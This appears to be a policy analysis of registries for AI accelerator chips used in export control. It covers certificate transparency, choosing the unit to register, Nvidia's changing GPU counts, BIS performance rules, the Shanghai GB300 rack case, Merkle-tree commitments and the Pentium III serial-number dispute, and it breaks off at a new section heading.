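DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, including many of the Dutch government's. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued false certificates, one of which covered Google's sites. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531 false certificates. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it did not tell the public. The Google certificate became public in late August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Browser makers then stopped accepting all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

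DigiNotar had no reliable record of the certificates it had signed. Its status service at first returned "good" for false certificates that it had no record of, because the protocol allows "good" to mean only that nobody has revoked the certificate. Nvidia's status service uses the same protocol.

An intruder in one of Nvidia's provisioning authorities could certify microcontrollers as H200s. An operator could then use the microcontrollers to stand in for GPUs it had sold. A registry that had recorded each chip's public key at the factory could expose the fraud. A false certificate with a new identifier would match no entry, and one with a real chip's identifier would contain a different public key from the one recorded, so the intruder would also have to alter the registry to avoid detection.

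Certificate transparency, which Google engineers developed after the DigiNotar case, makes it possible to detect changes to past records. Certificate authorities submit website certificates to public, searchable logs, and since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in them. Each log's operator computes a digest of each certificate, a short value that changes if the certificate does. It then combines the digests in pairs and repeats this with the results until one digest remains, which it signs and publishes. If the operator later removed or changed an old entry, the final digest would no longer be consistent with those already published.

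Checking a single entry in a log of 10 million chips requires only 24 digests of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes, from the operator. The checker can recompute the final digest from those.

A log does not prevent false certificates, so somebody has to check it for them. Website owners check web certificate logs for their own domain names. For chips, the vendor could look for certificates it had not ordered, and auditors could compare the number of entries with the foundry's output. Vendors may object that a public log would reveal how many chips they make. Publishing only digests would hide the identifiers but not the total, so the log might have to include dummy entries or restrict who can read it.

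A log would also speed up recovery if someone stole an authority's signing key. The theft would not compromise the device keys inside the chips. Nvidia keeps a list of the matching public keys, so it could create a new authority and certify them again without touching the GPUs, provided it could show that nobody had added to the list. Everyone who checks certificates would then have to replace their copy of the old root.

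### Chips that outlive their signatures

Today's GPUs use elliptic-curve signatures, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate a GPU's secret key from its public key. Anyone with such a computer could then forge signatures for every GPU whose public key is listed in a registry. No such computer exists, but a GPU sold in 2026 may still be running in the mid-2030s, and its owner cannot replace circuits or start-up code that the factory made permanent.

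NIST published its first standards for signatures that should resist quantum computers in August 2024. Its draft transition plan would end the use of elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. The main replacement, ML-DSA, has much larger keys and signatures. Nvidia's certificate chain has five certificates, each with one public key and one signature, and the attestation report adds another signature. With Nvidia's current elliptic curve, these total about 1 kilobyte. With the strongest version of ML-DSA, each public key takes 2,592 bytes and each signature 4,627, for a total of about 41 kilobytes. That is only about 4 gigabytes for 100,000 GPUs, so network traffic is not an obstacle. Storing the secret key is not an obstacle either, because a chip can regenerate it from a 32-byte seed.

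A GPU whose firmware can be updated might compute a new post-quantum (ML-DSA) key from the secret in its fuses and use its old key to sign a request for a new certificate. This is safe only while the old signature is hard to forge. After that, an attacker who can forge it could enrol their own key in the chip's name. The registry would therefore need to collect the new keys years before it needed them and record when each one arrived. A transparency log would help protect that record, because the hashes it relies on hold up much better against quantum computers than elliptic curves do.

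Building both classical and quantum-resistant keys into chips from the start is simpler. Caliptra added ML-DSA in its second version, so chips that use that version can have a quantum-resistant identity when they leave the factory. A registry could store both public keys at manufacture, even if it checked only one for some years.

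## Which unit to register: die, package, board, server or rack

A device key identifies the piece of silicon that holds it, but accelerators are sold inside larger assemblies. A registry has to choose which of these assemblies gets an entry.

- A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Beside an accelerator die sit memory stacks, each a pile of thin memory dies.
- A package is the sealed component that holds one or more accelerator dies and their memory stacks.
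- A board is a circuit board that carries one or more packages. A module is a small board, usually with one package, that plugs into a larger board.
- A server is a complete computer with its own general-purpose processors. Rack-sized systems use flat servers, or compute trays, that slide in and out like drawers.
- A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. In the newest systems it also links them into one machine.

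Four tests help compare these levels: whether the unit has its own identifier, whether a technician can swap it during a repair, whether it can compute alone, and whether an inspector can see it.

| Level | Own identifier | Swapped in repair | Computes alone | Visible to an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Yes, in its fuses | No | No | No |
| Memory stack | If its maker adds one | No | No | No |
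| Package | Yes, through its dies or the driver | Yes, usually with its module | Only on a board with a host computer | With the server open and the cooling off |
| Board or module | Yes, a serial number | Yes | Only with a host computer | With the server open |
| Server or tray | Yes, a serial number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rack | Yes, from its assembler | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

The die has the most durable identifier but is the hardest to inspect, and the opposite is true of the rack. The package is a reasonable compromise because it is the smallest unit that contains a whole accelerator. Its contents also stay the same for life, since nobody can remove a die or a memory stack without wrecking the package.

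A package with two accelerator dies presumably has two burned-in numbers, so its entry should list both. Otherwise an inspector who reads one die's number through the test pins might find only the other die's number in the registry.

### Counting one rack

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 shows how much the choice of unit matters. Nvidia lists this single liquid-cooled rack as having 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 Grace processors, the general-purpose chips that manage the GPUs' work. The Grace processors have 72 cores each, or 2,592 in total.

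Supermicro (2025), one of the companies that build the rack, puts four GPUs and two Grace processors in each compute tray. Each rack has 18 trays, in groups of ten and eight, and nine switches that link the GPUs. The trays hold 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors in total, which matches Nvidia's figures.

Each package has two GPU dies and up to 288 gigabytes of memory, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*, so the rack's 72 packages have 144 GPU dies. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB300 'Blackwell Ultra' AI GPU* describes memory stacks 12 layers high. If each layer holds 3 gigabytes, a stack holds 36 and a package needs eight stacks, which makes 576 stacks in the rack. The total memory would be 72 × 288 = 20,736 gigabytes, consistent with Nvidia's rounded 20 terabytes.

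| Level | Entries for one GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Rack | 1 |
| Compute trays | 18 |
| Grace processors | 36 |
| GPU packages | 72 |
| GPU dies | 144 |
| Memory stacks | 576 |

Registering every item in the table would take 847 entries for one rack. The table leaves out the boards between package and tray because the sources disagree about them. Nvidia uses the name "superchip" for a unit that combines Grace processors and GPUs. In the previous generation, the GB200, Nvidia counts one Grace processor and two GPUs as a superchip. TweakTown counts 36 superchips in a GB300 rack, which fits that definition. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a distributor's product page, describes a GB300 superchip with four GPUs and two processors, so 18 fill a rack. An honest seller filling in a form that asks for the number of superchips could therefore enter either 36 or 18 for the same rack.

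### When Nvidia changed what it calls a GPU

The word "GPU" has the same problem. In March 2025 Jensen Huang told Nvidia's annual conference that a Blackwell chip was two GPUs. "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong," he said, according to Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. From then on, each die would count as a GPU, although Nvidia would not rename Blackwell. He announced the next rack, Vera Rubin, as NVL144, but SemiAnalysis pointed out that it held 72 GPU packages, the same number as the GB200 NVL72.

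Nvidia went back to counting packages in January 2026 and renamed the rack NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said the company wanted to be consistent with Blackwell. Nvidia (2026) uses the new name in its own announcement.

Nvidia then reused the old names with new meanings. In 2025 it had also announced a rack for a later chip, Rubin Ultra, as NVL576. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that the number came from 144 packages with four dies each. By March 2026, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) in *Nvidia*, NVL144 meant a single rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages, and NVL576 meant eight smaller racks joined together.

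| Name | Date of use | Hardware | Packages | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | March 2025 | One rack | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | One rack | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | March 2025 | One rack | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | March 2026 | One rack | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | March 2026 | Eight racks | 576 | 2,304 |

Suppose a licence lets a company in the Gulf import 10,000 "GPUs" and doesn't define the word. The company could import 138 Vera Rubin racks if it counted packages but 69 if it counted dies. Sales statistics also depend on the unit. Huang said that the four largest cloud companies had bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and 1.8 million Blackwell packages so far in 2025. *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (Jander, 2025) reports the Blackwell figure as 3.6 million dies. Hopper has one die per package, so purchases had grown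 by 38 percent in packages and by 177 percent in dies.

Defining "GPU" as a package would make the count unambiguous but would create an incentive to put more into each package. A quota of 10,000 packages allows 20,000 dies if the customer buys Rubin and 40,000 if it buys Rubin Ultra. A quota of dies has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a newer die can be several times as fast as an older one.

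### Rules written in performance

US export rules mostly rate chips rather than count them. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), critics of the formula that then governed computer exports had proposed alternatives since 1999, including counting a computer's processors. The government found that the alternatives raised problems of definition or placed greater demands on vendors, and it adopted a new formula.

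Today's rules for accelerators use total processing performance, the speed rating behind the 12-million-unit limit on rented computing. Nvidia gives two 4-bit speeds for the GB300 rack. The lower, 1,080 petaflops, leaves out the gain from skipping zeros, which BIS does not count. That is 1,080,000 trillion operations a second, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a rating of 4.32 million for the rack, or 60,000 per package and 30,000 per die. The total is the same whether Nvidia counts packages or dies as GPUs, and two racks stay under 12 million while three exceed it.

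A per-chip limit depends on what counts as one chip. BIS adds up all the processing units on an integrated circuit, so two dies in one package get a single performance rating. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS reviews exports to China case by case only if the chip rates below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Two dies rated 15,000 each would rate 30,000 in one package and face a presumption of denial, but each could qualify for case-by-case review if packaged separately. The bandwidth limit also makes sense only for a whole package, because the memory sits beside the dies.

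Putting several chips on one board after the sale does not change their ratings. In its replies to comments on the October 2022 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the accelerator categories are based on the performance of a single chip, while an older category for computers adds up performance across several. A buyer could therefore link hundreds of chips that each fall below the threshold. BIS partly closed this gap in 2023 by setting a lower threshold for chips with high performance for their area. A registry could help close the rest of the gap by storing each package's rating and adding up the ratings at each site or for each owner.

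The rules do cover some larger equipment that contains a controlled chip. BIS refused a commenter's request to exempt computers with only one controlled chip, because exporters could evade the controls by assembling chips into computers. But the computer category covers only general-purpose computers. BIS says that it does not class DNA-sequencing machines, for example, as computers, whatever chip they contain. If someone built an accelerator into such a machine and later removed it, the registry entry for the package would still exist.

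A registry that covered only controlled chips would miss products that vendors design to fit under the limits. Nvidia's H20 rated about 2,370, just below a 2,400 limit in the 2023 rules, and the US government imposed a licence requirement on it anyway in April 2025. Such a registry would have had no record of the H20s already sold. It would be safer to register chips rated well below the current limit and to store each chip's rating, so that BIS could change the limit without anyone having to find old chips.

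Export paperwork mixes units and performance. A copy of the regulations hosted by CustomsMobile requires applicants to state the total aggregated rating of each item and attach a purchase order, whose quantity BIS will generally treat as the maximum. One order may list 72 GPUs and another a single rack. The January rule also requires an exporter to report how many units it has shipped in the United States. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that the exporter must certify that the total performance it sends to China and Macau is less than half of its US total. If the cap were in units, an exporter of two-die packages could ship twice as much by counting dies at home and packages abroad.

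BIS also requires an independent laboratory to check each shipment but lets it test a representative sample. A sample can confirm the chip model but doesn't give the registry a list of the individual chips.

### Parents, children and a failed module

Each level of hardware fits inside the next, so a registry can link each unit's entry to the entry for the unit that contains it. Each link records the child (such as a package), the parent (such as a board), the child's position, and the dates the connection began and ended. When a unit moves, the registry should close the old link rather than overwrite it, so that investigators can still see the history.

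The link between a die and its package never changes, so the registry could copy it once from the packaging plant's records. Links higher up change more often. CRN Asia reports that the Vera Rubin rack has cable-free trays, which Nvidia says make assembly and service 18 times faster.

Nested records save work. When an owner moves a rack from Singapore to Johor, it updates one location and the registry applies the change to all 72 packages in the rack. But if somebody had removed four GPUs before the move without recording it, the registry would wrongly list those in Johor too.

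A repair shows how the links work. Suppose that module M-1007, in slot 3 of an eight-GPU server, fails on 4 May.

1. The operator removes M-1007 and reports it. The registry closes its link to slot 3 and marks it as on its way to the vendor.
2. The vendor sends M-2210, which has had an entry since it left the factory. The operator installs it, reads its identifier and reports that it is in slot 3.
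3. The vendor's repair centre receives M-1007, checks its identifier and confirms that it has arrived.
4. The vendor either repairs M-1007 and reports its next owner, or destroys it and closes the entry.

Now suppose the operator forgets to report the swap. The registry still lists M-1007 in slot 3. At the next remote check, the server reports M-2210, which the registry lists in the vendor's stockroom. Some weeks later, a check finds the repaired M-1007 in a customer's data centre in Frankfurt. The registry now has the wrong location for both chips, although nobody has acted in bad faith.

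An operator that has 10,000 GPUs, replaces 3 percent of them a year and fails to report one swap in 20 would add 15 such errors to the registry each year. A dishonest operator could hide diversion among these errors by reporting working modules as failed and selling them. The vendor's confirmation in step 3 is the main protection, so the registry should set a deadline for it and treat any module not confirmed by then as missing.

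A dead module is also the easiest to fake, because it may be unable to sign a challenge. An operator could put M-1007's label on a broken older module, return it and keep the real one. The repair centre would need to read the number in the die's fuses, if the damage allows, or at least check that the returned part is the right model.

### Only packages, or only servers

The case for registering only packages is that export rules rate packages and smugglers want them. A package also keeps its identity when an owner breaks up a server for parts. A few vendors could enrol every package at the factory, and a GB300 rack would need 72 entries instead of 847.

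Registering packages is difficult because the people who handle accelerators between the factory and the data centre never see the packages. A distributor that resold an unopened rack would have to report 72 transfers, copying the serial numbers from somebody else's packing list. A customs officer would have to open the rack or switch it on to check any of those numbers.

Registering only whole servers suits these people much better. Companies buy, insure and ship whole servers, and each one has a serial number on the outside. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that journalists used such a number to trace a GB300 rack in Shanghai to its manufacturer. Such a rack can also weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, so it is harder to lose than a module.

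A server's serial number stays the same when its GPUs are replaced. An owner could replace eight H200s with eight older GPUs and still pass every check of the server's label. The number of servers is also a poor measure of computing power, because one "server" might be a tray with four GPUs or, if the seller treats a whole rack as one product, a machine with 72.

A registry can avoid this weakness and keep most of the convenience of server records by registering each package and using the server's serial number as a shortcut. The server maker would file the list of packages in each machine, which it already keeps. Distributors would report only the serial number on the crate, and the registry would record the transfer for every package on the list. The final buyer would read the packages' identifiers when it first switched the machine on and report any that differed from the list.

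Any difference would have arisen after the server maker filed its list, which narrows the search to the companies that had the crate in between. After that, anyone who took a server apart would have to report where each package went. Modules and cards sold separately aren't covered by a server's record, so their sellers would have to report each one.

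## What a registry records and who may read it

In November 2026, Bloomberg's journalists used a serial number to trace the Shanghai rack to its manufacturer, but not to its first buyer. A company named Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the rack, a GB300 NVL72, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million in NDTV Profit's copy of the Bloomberg report). The journalists took the serial number from documents sent to Chinese regulators and entered it into a public warranty database, which returned the manufacturer, Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan, and a matching model name. Gigabyte declined to tell them who had first bought the rack or when, citing company policy.

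Bloomberg published its report on 27 November, and Gigabyte held a press conference three days later. The company had traced the number to a late-2025 shipment to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. It still did not name the customer, and it said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

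| Record | What it showed | Who held it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan documents | Serial number and borrower | The lender and Chinese regulators | Bloomberg saw them |
| Warranty database | Maker and model | An operator Bloomberg did not name | Anyone with the serial number |
| Gigabyte's sales record | First buyer and shipping date | Gigabyte | Gigabyte, and any authority with the power to demand it |
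| Records of later movements | How the rack left Malaysia | Perhaps the Malaysian customer | No outsider so far |

The buyer's name was therefore on record, but the people looking for it had no right to see it. Journalists can ask a company for its sales records but cannot force it to hand them over. Malaysia's government had no list of buyers. Gigabyte says it received export permits before shipping, so whichever authority issued them presumably has the name too. That authority may not be BIS, because US rules did not require a licence for most sales to Malaysia until 19 November 2026.

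Gigabyte's spokesman also disputed part of the story, saying in Malaysiakini's *台厂技嘉喊冤“也是受害者”,大马再陷AI芯片转运疑云* that the company's records prove only that the rack reached Malaysia and that he saw no proof it was in Shanghai. His objection has some force, because a number in a loan document is a borrower's claim, and a borrower can copy a number from a sticker. But the bank had a reason to check the machine before lending against it.

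Records without serial numbers were much less useful. Another borrower, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same data centre. The filing gave model names with a Gigabyte prefix but no serial numbers. In May 2025 the company received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis" but under the product code for computing servers, at $264,108 each, which suggests about 42 machines. The document can't be used to identify the individual machines.

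Reuters found servers in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment that companies have pledged as collateral for loans. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* gives a total of up to 764 servers and modules, but the records do not show whether these held restricted chips or how they entered China.

### Six fields

A chip registry could answer most of the questions in the Shanghai case with six facts about each accelerator package.

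| Field | Question it answers | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which chip is this? | Forgers can put the number on fakes, and rivals can estimate production |
| Model | Does it need an export licence? | Little, unless someone can count the entries |
| Maker | Who can confirm that it is genuine? | Almost none |
| Owner | Who has to account for it? | Competitors learn who buys from whom, and how much |
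| Declared site | Where should an inspector find it? | Thieves and saboteurs get a list of targets |
| Status | Should it be running, in transit, under repair or destroyed? | Smugglers learn which chips investigators are looking for |

The owner field needs a careful definition because companies often finance servers through leases. In a sale and leaseback, a data centre sells its servers to a leasing company and rents them back, so the legal owner changes but the machines stay where they are. Shanghai Kezhan borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. If that deal transferred the title, a registry of legal owners would list the leasing firm, which may never have handled the servers. The field should name the company that physically controls the chip and note the legal owner if different.

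A registry can store the street address of a chip's declared site and show most readers only the country. An inspector needs the address, but an official who wants to know whether a chip is still in Malaysia needs only the country. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list a similar advantage for location checks built into chips, which might reveal only a chip's general location.

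Fields that look harmless on their own can be sensitive when combined. A competitor who saw the model, site and date fields could learn that an AI company received 50,000 of the newest accelerators in March, and so roughly when it might start training its next model.

For this reason a registry should leave out facts it doesn't need, such as prices. It probably shouldn't list the people who rent the chips either, even though the November 2026 rule depends on them, because a cloud company's customers can change every hour. The operator can keep those records and show them to BIS when asked. Gigabyte already handles rental contracts in roughly this way. According to UDN's *伺服器遭轉賣上海？*, the company told reporters that customers must supply copies and may black out commercial details, but the copies must show who finally rents the machines.

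### Seven events

An entry starts when the factory finishes the chip and changes only when somebody reports an event.

| Event | Who reports it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip vendor | A new entry begins, with the vendor as owner |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | Owner |
| Export | The exporter | Site becomes the destination country, and status becomes "in transit" |
| Installation | The data-centre operator | Site becomes an address, and status becomes "in service" |
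| Repair | The operator and the repair centre | Site and status, but not owner |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | Owner, and site if the chip moves |
| Destruction | The owner and the recycler | Status becomes "destroyed", and the entry stays |

Each report should include a date and the name of the company that made it. Both the seller and the buyer should report a sale. If only the seller reports, it can name a shell company that knows nothing about the chips. A buyer that confirms a sale may still be dishonest, but it has accepted responsibility on the record.

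Under these rules, the history of the Shanghai rack would start with 72 entries from Nvidia. Gigabyte would file the list of packages in the rack, then the sale to its Malaysian customer and the export. The customer would confirm the sale and report the address where it installed the rack. An investigator with the serial number from the loan documents would see, within seconds, the customer's name and the last location the customer claimed for the rack.

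The registry would not show how the rack got to Shanghai, because whoever sent it there would be unlikely to have reported the export. But the customer would be the last company on record and would have to produce the rack or explain its absence. If the customer had never reported an installation, the registry could have flagged the rack months before a journalist found it in a bank's paperwork.

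Exemptions could easily undermine a registry. Gigabyte describes the rack as a sample unit, and companies often handle samples, loans and trial machines outside their normal sales process. A registry that covered only commercial sales would have left out 72 of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

### One number at a time, or the whole list

The warranty database is an example of public lookup, in which anyone can learn the maker and model, but only by entering a serial number. This lets customs officers, lenders, journalists and second-hand buyers do some of the checking with almost no loss of privacy for anyone.

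The answer should include nothing more. Revealing a chip's status would help smugglers, as it does in Nvidia's certificate service, and naming its owner would let a competitor compile a customer list. Public lookup is another reason to give chips random public numbers, because someone could query consecutive numbers and count how many chips of each model exist. Limiting queries per user would slow down guessing.

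A yes-or-no query reveals less than a lookup because the reader must already have a claim to check. A bank might ask whether a rack belongs to the company that wants to borrow against it. If the answer were no, the bank would not learn who owns the rack.

Someone could still find the owner's name by asking repeated questions. If only 200 companies could plausibly own a rack, trying them one by one would take at most 199 questions. The registry could prevent this by requiring a one-time code from the owner. Britain's driver licensing agency uses such codes to let drivers share their records with car-hire companies. If a seller could not provide a code, the bank would have good reason to refuse the deal.

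Export investigators need to search for missing chips in bulk, but the Semiconductor Industry Association wants to limit that access. As a compromise, the registry could first show investigators only totals and let them request names only for chips that appear to be missing. For example, it might show 40,000 packages in Malaysia, of which 300 have had no installation report for six months, and investigators could request names only for those 300. The registry could also require two officials to approve each request and keep a log for outside auditors. These measures would make abuse easier to detect, but they would not stop a dishonest official from photographing a screen.

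Foreign governments are a harder case. Besides asking Washington for buyers' names, Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to share its list of buyers and its know-your-customer records (records of the checks a seller makes on who is behind a customer), according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Malaysia has a reasonable claim to the entries for chips in the country, because its customs officers are the ones who could stop a crate at the airport. A national view of the registry could show only those entries and alert Malaysia whenever an exporter adds a chip.

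Malaysian officers who recognised a crate from the list might not yet have the power to hold it. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop the physical re-export of chips. Wider access also makes leaks more likely, and smugglers would pay well for a list of the chips that customs was watching.

Some companies want governments to do this work anyway. One server maker told UDN that it was unrealistic to expect manufacturers to follow racks after the sale, and that tracing resales was a matter between states. Others in the trade told the paper that Nvidia was best placed to trace resales because it makes the final decision on who may buy.

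A treaty registry would have to disclose some information to rival states. Scher and Thiergart assume that states trying to evade an AI agreement would be well resourced, and the United States would not give such a state the addresses of its data centres. It might agree to share regional totals and to open individual entries only to inspectors already on site with the chips.

### What US law keeps secret

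Much of the information that a registry would hold already reaches BIS, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it confidential. Officials must withhold from the public what they obtain through licence applications, reporting requirements and investigations, even in response to freedom-of-information requests. The Commerce Secretary can release the information after deciding that its release is in the national interest. Congressional committees with responsibility for the subject can demand it, but they cannot publish it unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is against the national interest.

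If exporters had to file registry entries under BIS's reporting rules, the entries would presumably be confidential too. Investigators could use them, but BIS could not offer a public lookup without a decision by the Secretary or a change in the law. Vendors could more easily run the lookup themselves, because the Act restricts officials, not companies. A vendor can publish the maker and model for any serial number, as the warranty database shows.

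The Act bars public disclosure, which arguably does not include giving Malaysian customs a list in confidence. However, The Straits Times reports that Malaysia wants the names to create records in "the public registry". If anyone could read that registry, and BIS had taken the names from licence files, Malaysia would be publishing what US law keeps secret. Washington would probably ask for a promise of confidentiality before sharing the names. Nvidia could give Malaysia its customer list without involving BIS, but its contracts with those customers may forbid it.

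### Committing to a list without publishing it

Access rules limit who can read a registry, but they don't stop the people who run it from deleting or altering entries. A commitment makes such changes detectable. The holder of a list publishes a short value that is tied to the list's exact contents but reveals nothing about them. If anyone later changes or deletes an entry, the list no longer matches the published value.

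Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a commitment to its record of chip identifiers before any particular dispute begins, because people will trust a value that predates the dispute. He points out that in August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's trade secrets, and that investigators found photographs of more than 1,000 confidential images from the company's screens. An insider who can do that might also alter production records to hide diverted chips.

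The method uses a hash function, which calculates a digest from an input. The most common one, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

TSMC could hash its whole list at once, but it would then have to reveal the whole list to prove that one chip was on it. A Merkle tree, the structure used in certificate transparency logs, avoids this by combining digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. As a toy example, suppose four chips have the digests 41, 17, 68 and 25, and each pair is combined by squaring the left digest, adding three times the right and taking the remainder after division by 97.

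1. Chips 1 and 2: 41² + 3 × 17 = 1,732, which leaves 83.
2. Chips 3 and 4: 68² + 3 × 25 = 4,699, which leaves 43.
3. The root: 83² + 3 × 43 = 7,018, which leaves 34.

TSMC publishes 34. Later it wants to prove to an inspector that chip 3 was on the list. It gives the inspector the chip's record, from which they calculate 68, and two other digests, 25 and 83. The inspector combines 68 with 25 to get 43, then 83 with 43 to get 34, which matches. They have learned nothing about the other chips except two digests. If an insider had changed chip 3's record so that its digest became 69, the root would have come out as 57. (This rule is easy to cheat, since many numbers leave the same remainder. SHA-256 is not.)

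Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of chips it can hold and adds one digest to the proof. A tree for four million chips needs 22 levels, because 2²² is 4,194,304, so the proof is 22 digests, or 704 bytes.

Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a new root whenever it adds a batch of chips and keep everything below the root private, showing entries to cleared inspectors only if needed. TSMC should also be able to prove that each new tree contains the old one unchanged. Otherwise an insider could alter an old entry, build a new tree from the altered list and hope that nobody checked it against the earlier root.

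### Why the identifiers need salt

A digest hides its input only if nobody can guess the input, and ECIDs follow a predictable pattern. With 25 wafers in a lot, about 60 dies on a wafer and 10 million possible lot numbers, there are

25 × 60 × 10,000,000 = 15 billion

candidates. A high-end gaming graphics card can compute roughly 20 billion SHA-256 digests a second, so it could try every candidate in about a second. Anyone who got hold of a chip's digest could work out its ECID.

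If TSMC kept its list in production order, a customer with enough proofs could estimate what share of its dies work, one of the figures a foundry guards most closely. Every proof includes the digest of the neighbouring chip, which would usually be another die from the same wafer. Someone who knew their own chip's ECID could find the neighbour's in about 60 guesses. If the neighbour turned out to be two positions away, the die in between had probably failed its tests. The root alone would not allow such guessing, because it depends on millions of chips at once.

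TSMC can prevent this by adding a salt, a random value, to each chip's record before hashing it. With a 16-byte salt, an attacker would have to guess among 2¹²⁸ possible salts as well as the 15 billion identifiers. Each chip needs its own salt, because the first proof would reveal a shared one and the guessing could start again. Salts for four million chips take up 64 megabytes. TSMC would have to keep them as carefully as the list, because without a chip's salt it could no longer prove that the chip was on the list.

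Cankaya wants batch sizes to stay secret, but the length of a proof reveals the approximate size of the list even when the entries are salted. A proof with 22 digests means that the tree has between about 2.1 and 4.2 million entries. TSMC could hide the real number by mixing in dummy entries until the tree reached a fixed size. Padding the tree to 16.8 million entries would add only two digests to each proof.

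### What if the first list was wrong?

Cankaya assumes that TSMC has the list. His title says that it "most definitely" does, but his text says only "in all likelihood", and he cites no TSMC document. TSMC surely tracks its own wafers and dies, but its records may not link each die to the number in its fuses, because a designer can hire another firm to test its wafers, and that firm might burn in the numbers. In that case the commitment would have to come from the tester or from Nvidia.

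The proposal also assumes that the list was complete when TSMC committed to it. The hash can reveal later changes to the list, but not errors that were already in it. If someone had removed 10,000 chips the day before, the root would match the shorter list, and every proof drawn from it would still be valid.

Cankaya considers this in a footnote and finds it contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and pressure TSMC into hiding them without any employee speaking up. This is a fair answer for chips made years ago, but it is less convincing for future chips. TSMC would add a new batch every few weeks, and each batch has to be complete too. By then the governments concerned would know about the list and have a reason to keep chips off it. Cankaya's case for acting soon also rests on the danger that an insider could tamper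 with the records, which could have happened before the first root.

TSMC could make omissions much easier to spot by listing every die it makes, including the failures. A list of only good chips has many gaps, so one more wouldn't stand out. If every wafer must have an entry for all 60 positions, hiding a die means marking it as scrap, and auditors can ask to see the scrap. Hiding a wafer would leave a gap in the lot. Hiding a whole lot would leave the list looking complete, so auditors would have to compare it with other records, such as TSMC's purchases of blank wafers.

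A registry can list every chip and still name the wrong customer for one. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one in a Huawei accelerator. TSMC could have listed every die it made for Sophgo with the correct number.

Cankaya also hopes that with a list from TSMC, the United States and China would not have to trust each other's records. Beijing may not see TSMC as neutral, since the company follows US export rules. The list also would not cover the accelerators that SMIC makes for Huawei.

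A commitment can't force anyone to open the record either. Gigabyte would not name its customer, and no authority had asked it to, but nobody has accused it of altering its sales records. Commitments to sales records could help a little with the dispute that followed. If Gigabyte had published a root for its sales in December 2025, it could now prove to an investigator that the Malaysian sale was on its books long before Bloomberg called. Cankaya cites a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin that goes further by having each company sign a chip's ECID together with a record of the handover. The file would then include the Malaysian customer's signature, and the customer could not claim that the rack had never arrived.

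## The Pentium III serial number and the dispute over trusted computing

Access rules protect the registry's copy of an identifier, but the chip also carries a copy. If every program on a machine can read the chip's copy, anyone can build a private registry without permission. Intel faced this objection in January 1999, when it announced that each new Pentium III processor would have a serial number that software could read. Intel made about 85 percent of the world's computer processors, according to *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products*, so most new PCs would soon have had such a number. Intel dropped the feature sixteen months later.

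### How software read the number

The Pentium III's serial number had 96 bits, which a program could get by running the CPUID instruction twice (Intel, 1999). The first run returned 32 bits giving the processor's type, family, model and revision, which were the same for every chip of that version. The second returned 64 bits that were supposed to differ from chip to chip. CPUID needs no special permission, so any program could run it, including a small one that a website sent to a visitor's browser.

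Intel told programmers not to treat the Pentium III serial number as unique without some further check, because a processor running outside its recommended conditions might report a wrong number or another chip's number.

The Register's *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000) reproduces the answers Intel prepared for PC makers in March 1999. Companies would use the number to track their machines, and online shoppers would get an extra check on top of a user name and password.

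The serial number was a weak way to identify online shoppers from the start. *Intel's Processor ID* (Schneier, 1999) compared it to a national identity card, which works only if the merchant can examine the card for signs of forgery. A website cannot make that check on a processor's serial number, and a remote registry cannot make it on a GPU's for the same reason. IT World Canada added that a shop needs to identify a person, while the number identifies a processor, and people move between computers.

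Gladman's *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (1999), written for the campaign group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), mentioned two uses much closer to those of an accelerator registry. The number could help trace stolen processors and could expose dealers who ran slow processors above their rated speed and sold them as faster ones. Intel did not seem to be pursuing either use.

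### An off switch that reset itself

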